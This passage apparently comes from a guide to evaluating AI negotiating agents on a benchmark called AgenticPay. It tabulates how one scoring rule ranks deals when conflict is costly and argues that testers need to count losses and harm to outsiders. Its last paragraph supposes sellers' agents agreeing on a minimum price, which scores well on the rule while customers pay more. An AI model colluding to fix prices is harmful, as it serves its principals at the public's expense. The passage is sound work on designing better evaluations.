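AgenticPay's scoring rule gives different results when a breakdown destroys more. The table applies the rule again to the dispute over 100 units, first with a fight in which each side loses 10 and then with one in which each loses 80. In the second case, the fight leaves A with −20 and B with −40, so even the lopsided deal is better for both.

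| Outcome | Score if fighting costs each side 10 | Score if fighting costs each side 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-gains deal | 100 | 100 |
| Equal-shares deal | 20 | 99 |
| Wasteful deal | 37 | 90 |
| Lopsided deal | −3 | 85 |
| Fight | −3 | −3 |

With the more destructive fight, every deal scores at least 85, so the rule almost becomes a simple test of whether the parties avoided conflict. This supports the view that avoiding conflict matters most when the stakes are high. But the lopsided deal also looks nearly fair under the rule, because B gains so much by escaping the fight. A tester who cares about the division has to measure it separately, for instance by comparing the parties' shares of the 100 units.

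The fight gets the same score even though the damage has risen from 20 units to 160. An agent that reached the equal-gains deal in 99 disputes and fought in one would average about 99 points in both cases. If breakdowns can be disastrous, the tester needs to count the actual losses or treat any avoidable fight as a failure, however well the other negotiations went.

The answer changes again when a fight harms people outside the negotiation. Suppose a fight between A and B would also leave their neighbours 50 units worse off. If A insists on the lopsided deal, B does better by fighting, but signing would leave A, B and the neighbours 70 units better off in total than a fight would. An evaluation that blamed only B's agent for the fight would teach agents to surrender to anyone willing to endanger bystanders. A better evaluation would also penalise A's agent for the demand, since the equal-gains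 deal would have protected the neighbours without making B worse off.

Agreements can also harm outsiders. If three sellers' agents agree on a minimum price, they may avoid a price war, increase their joint profit and share it equally. The sellers would then score better on conflict avoidance, efficiency and fairness, but their customers would pay more. A tester therefore has to decide whose payoffs to include before choosing between these standards.
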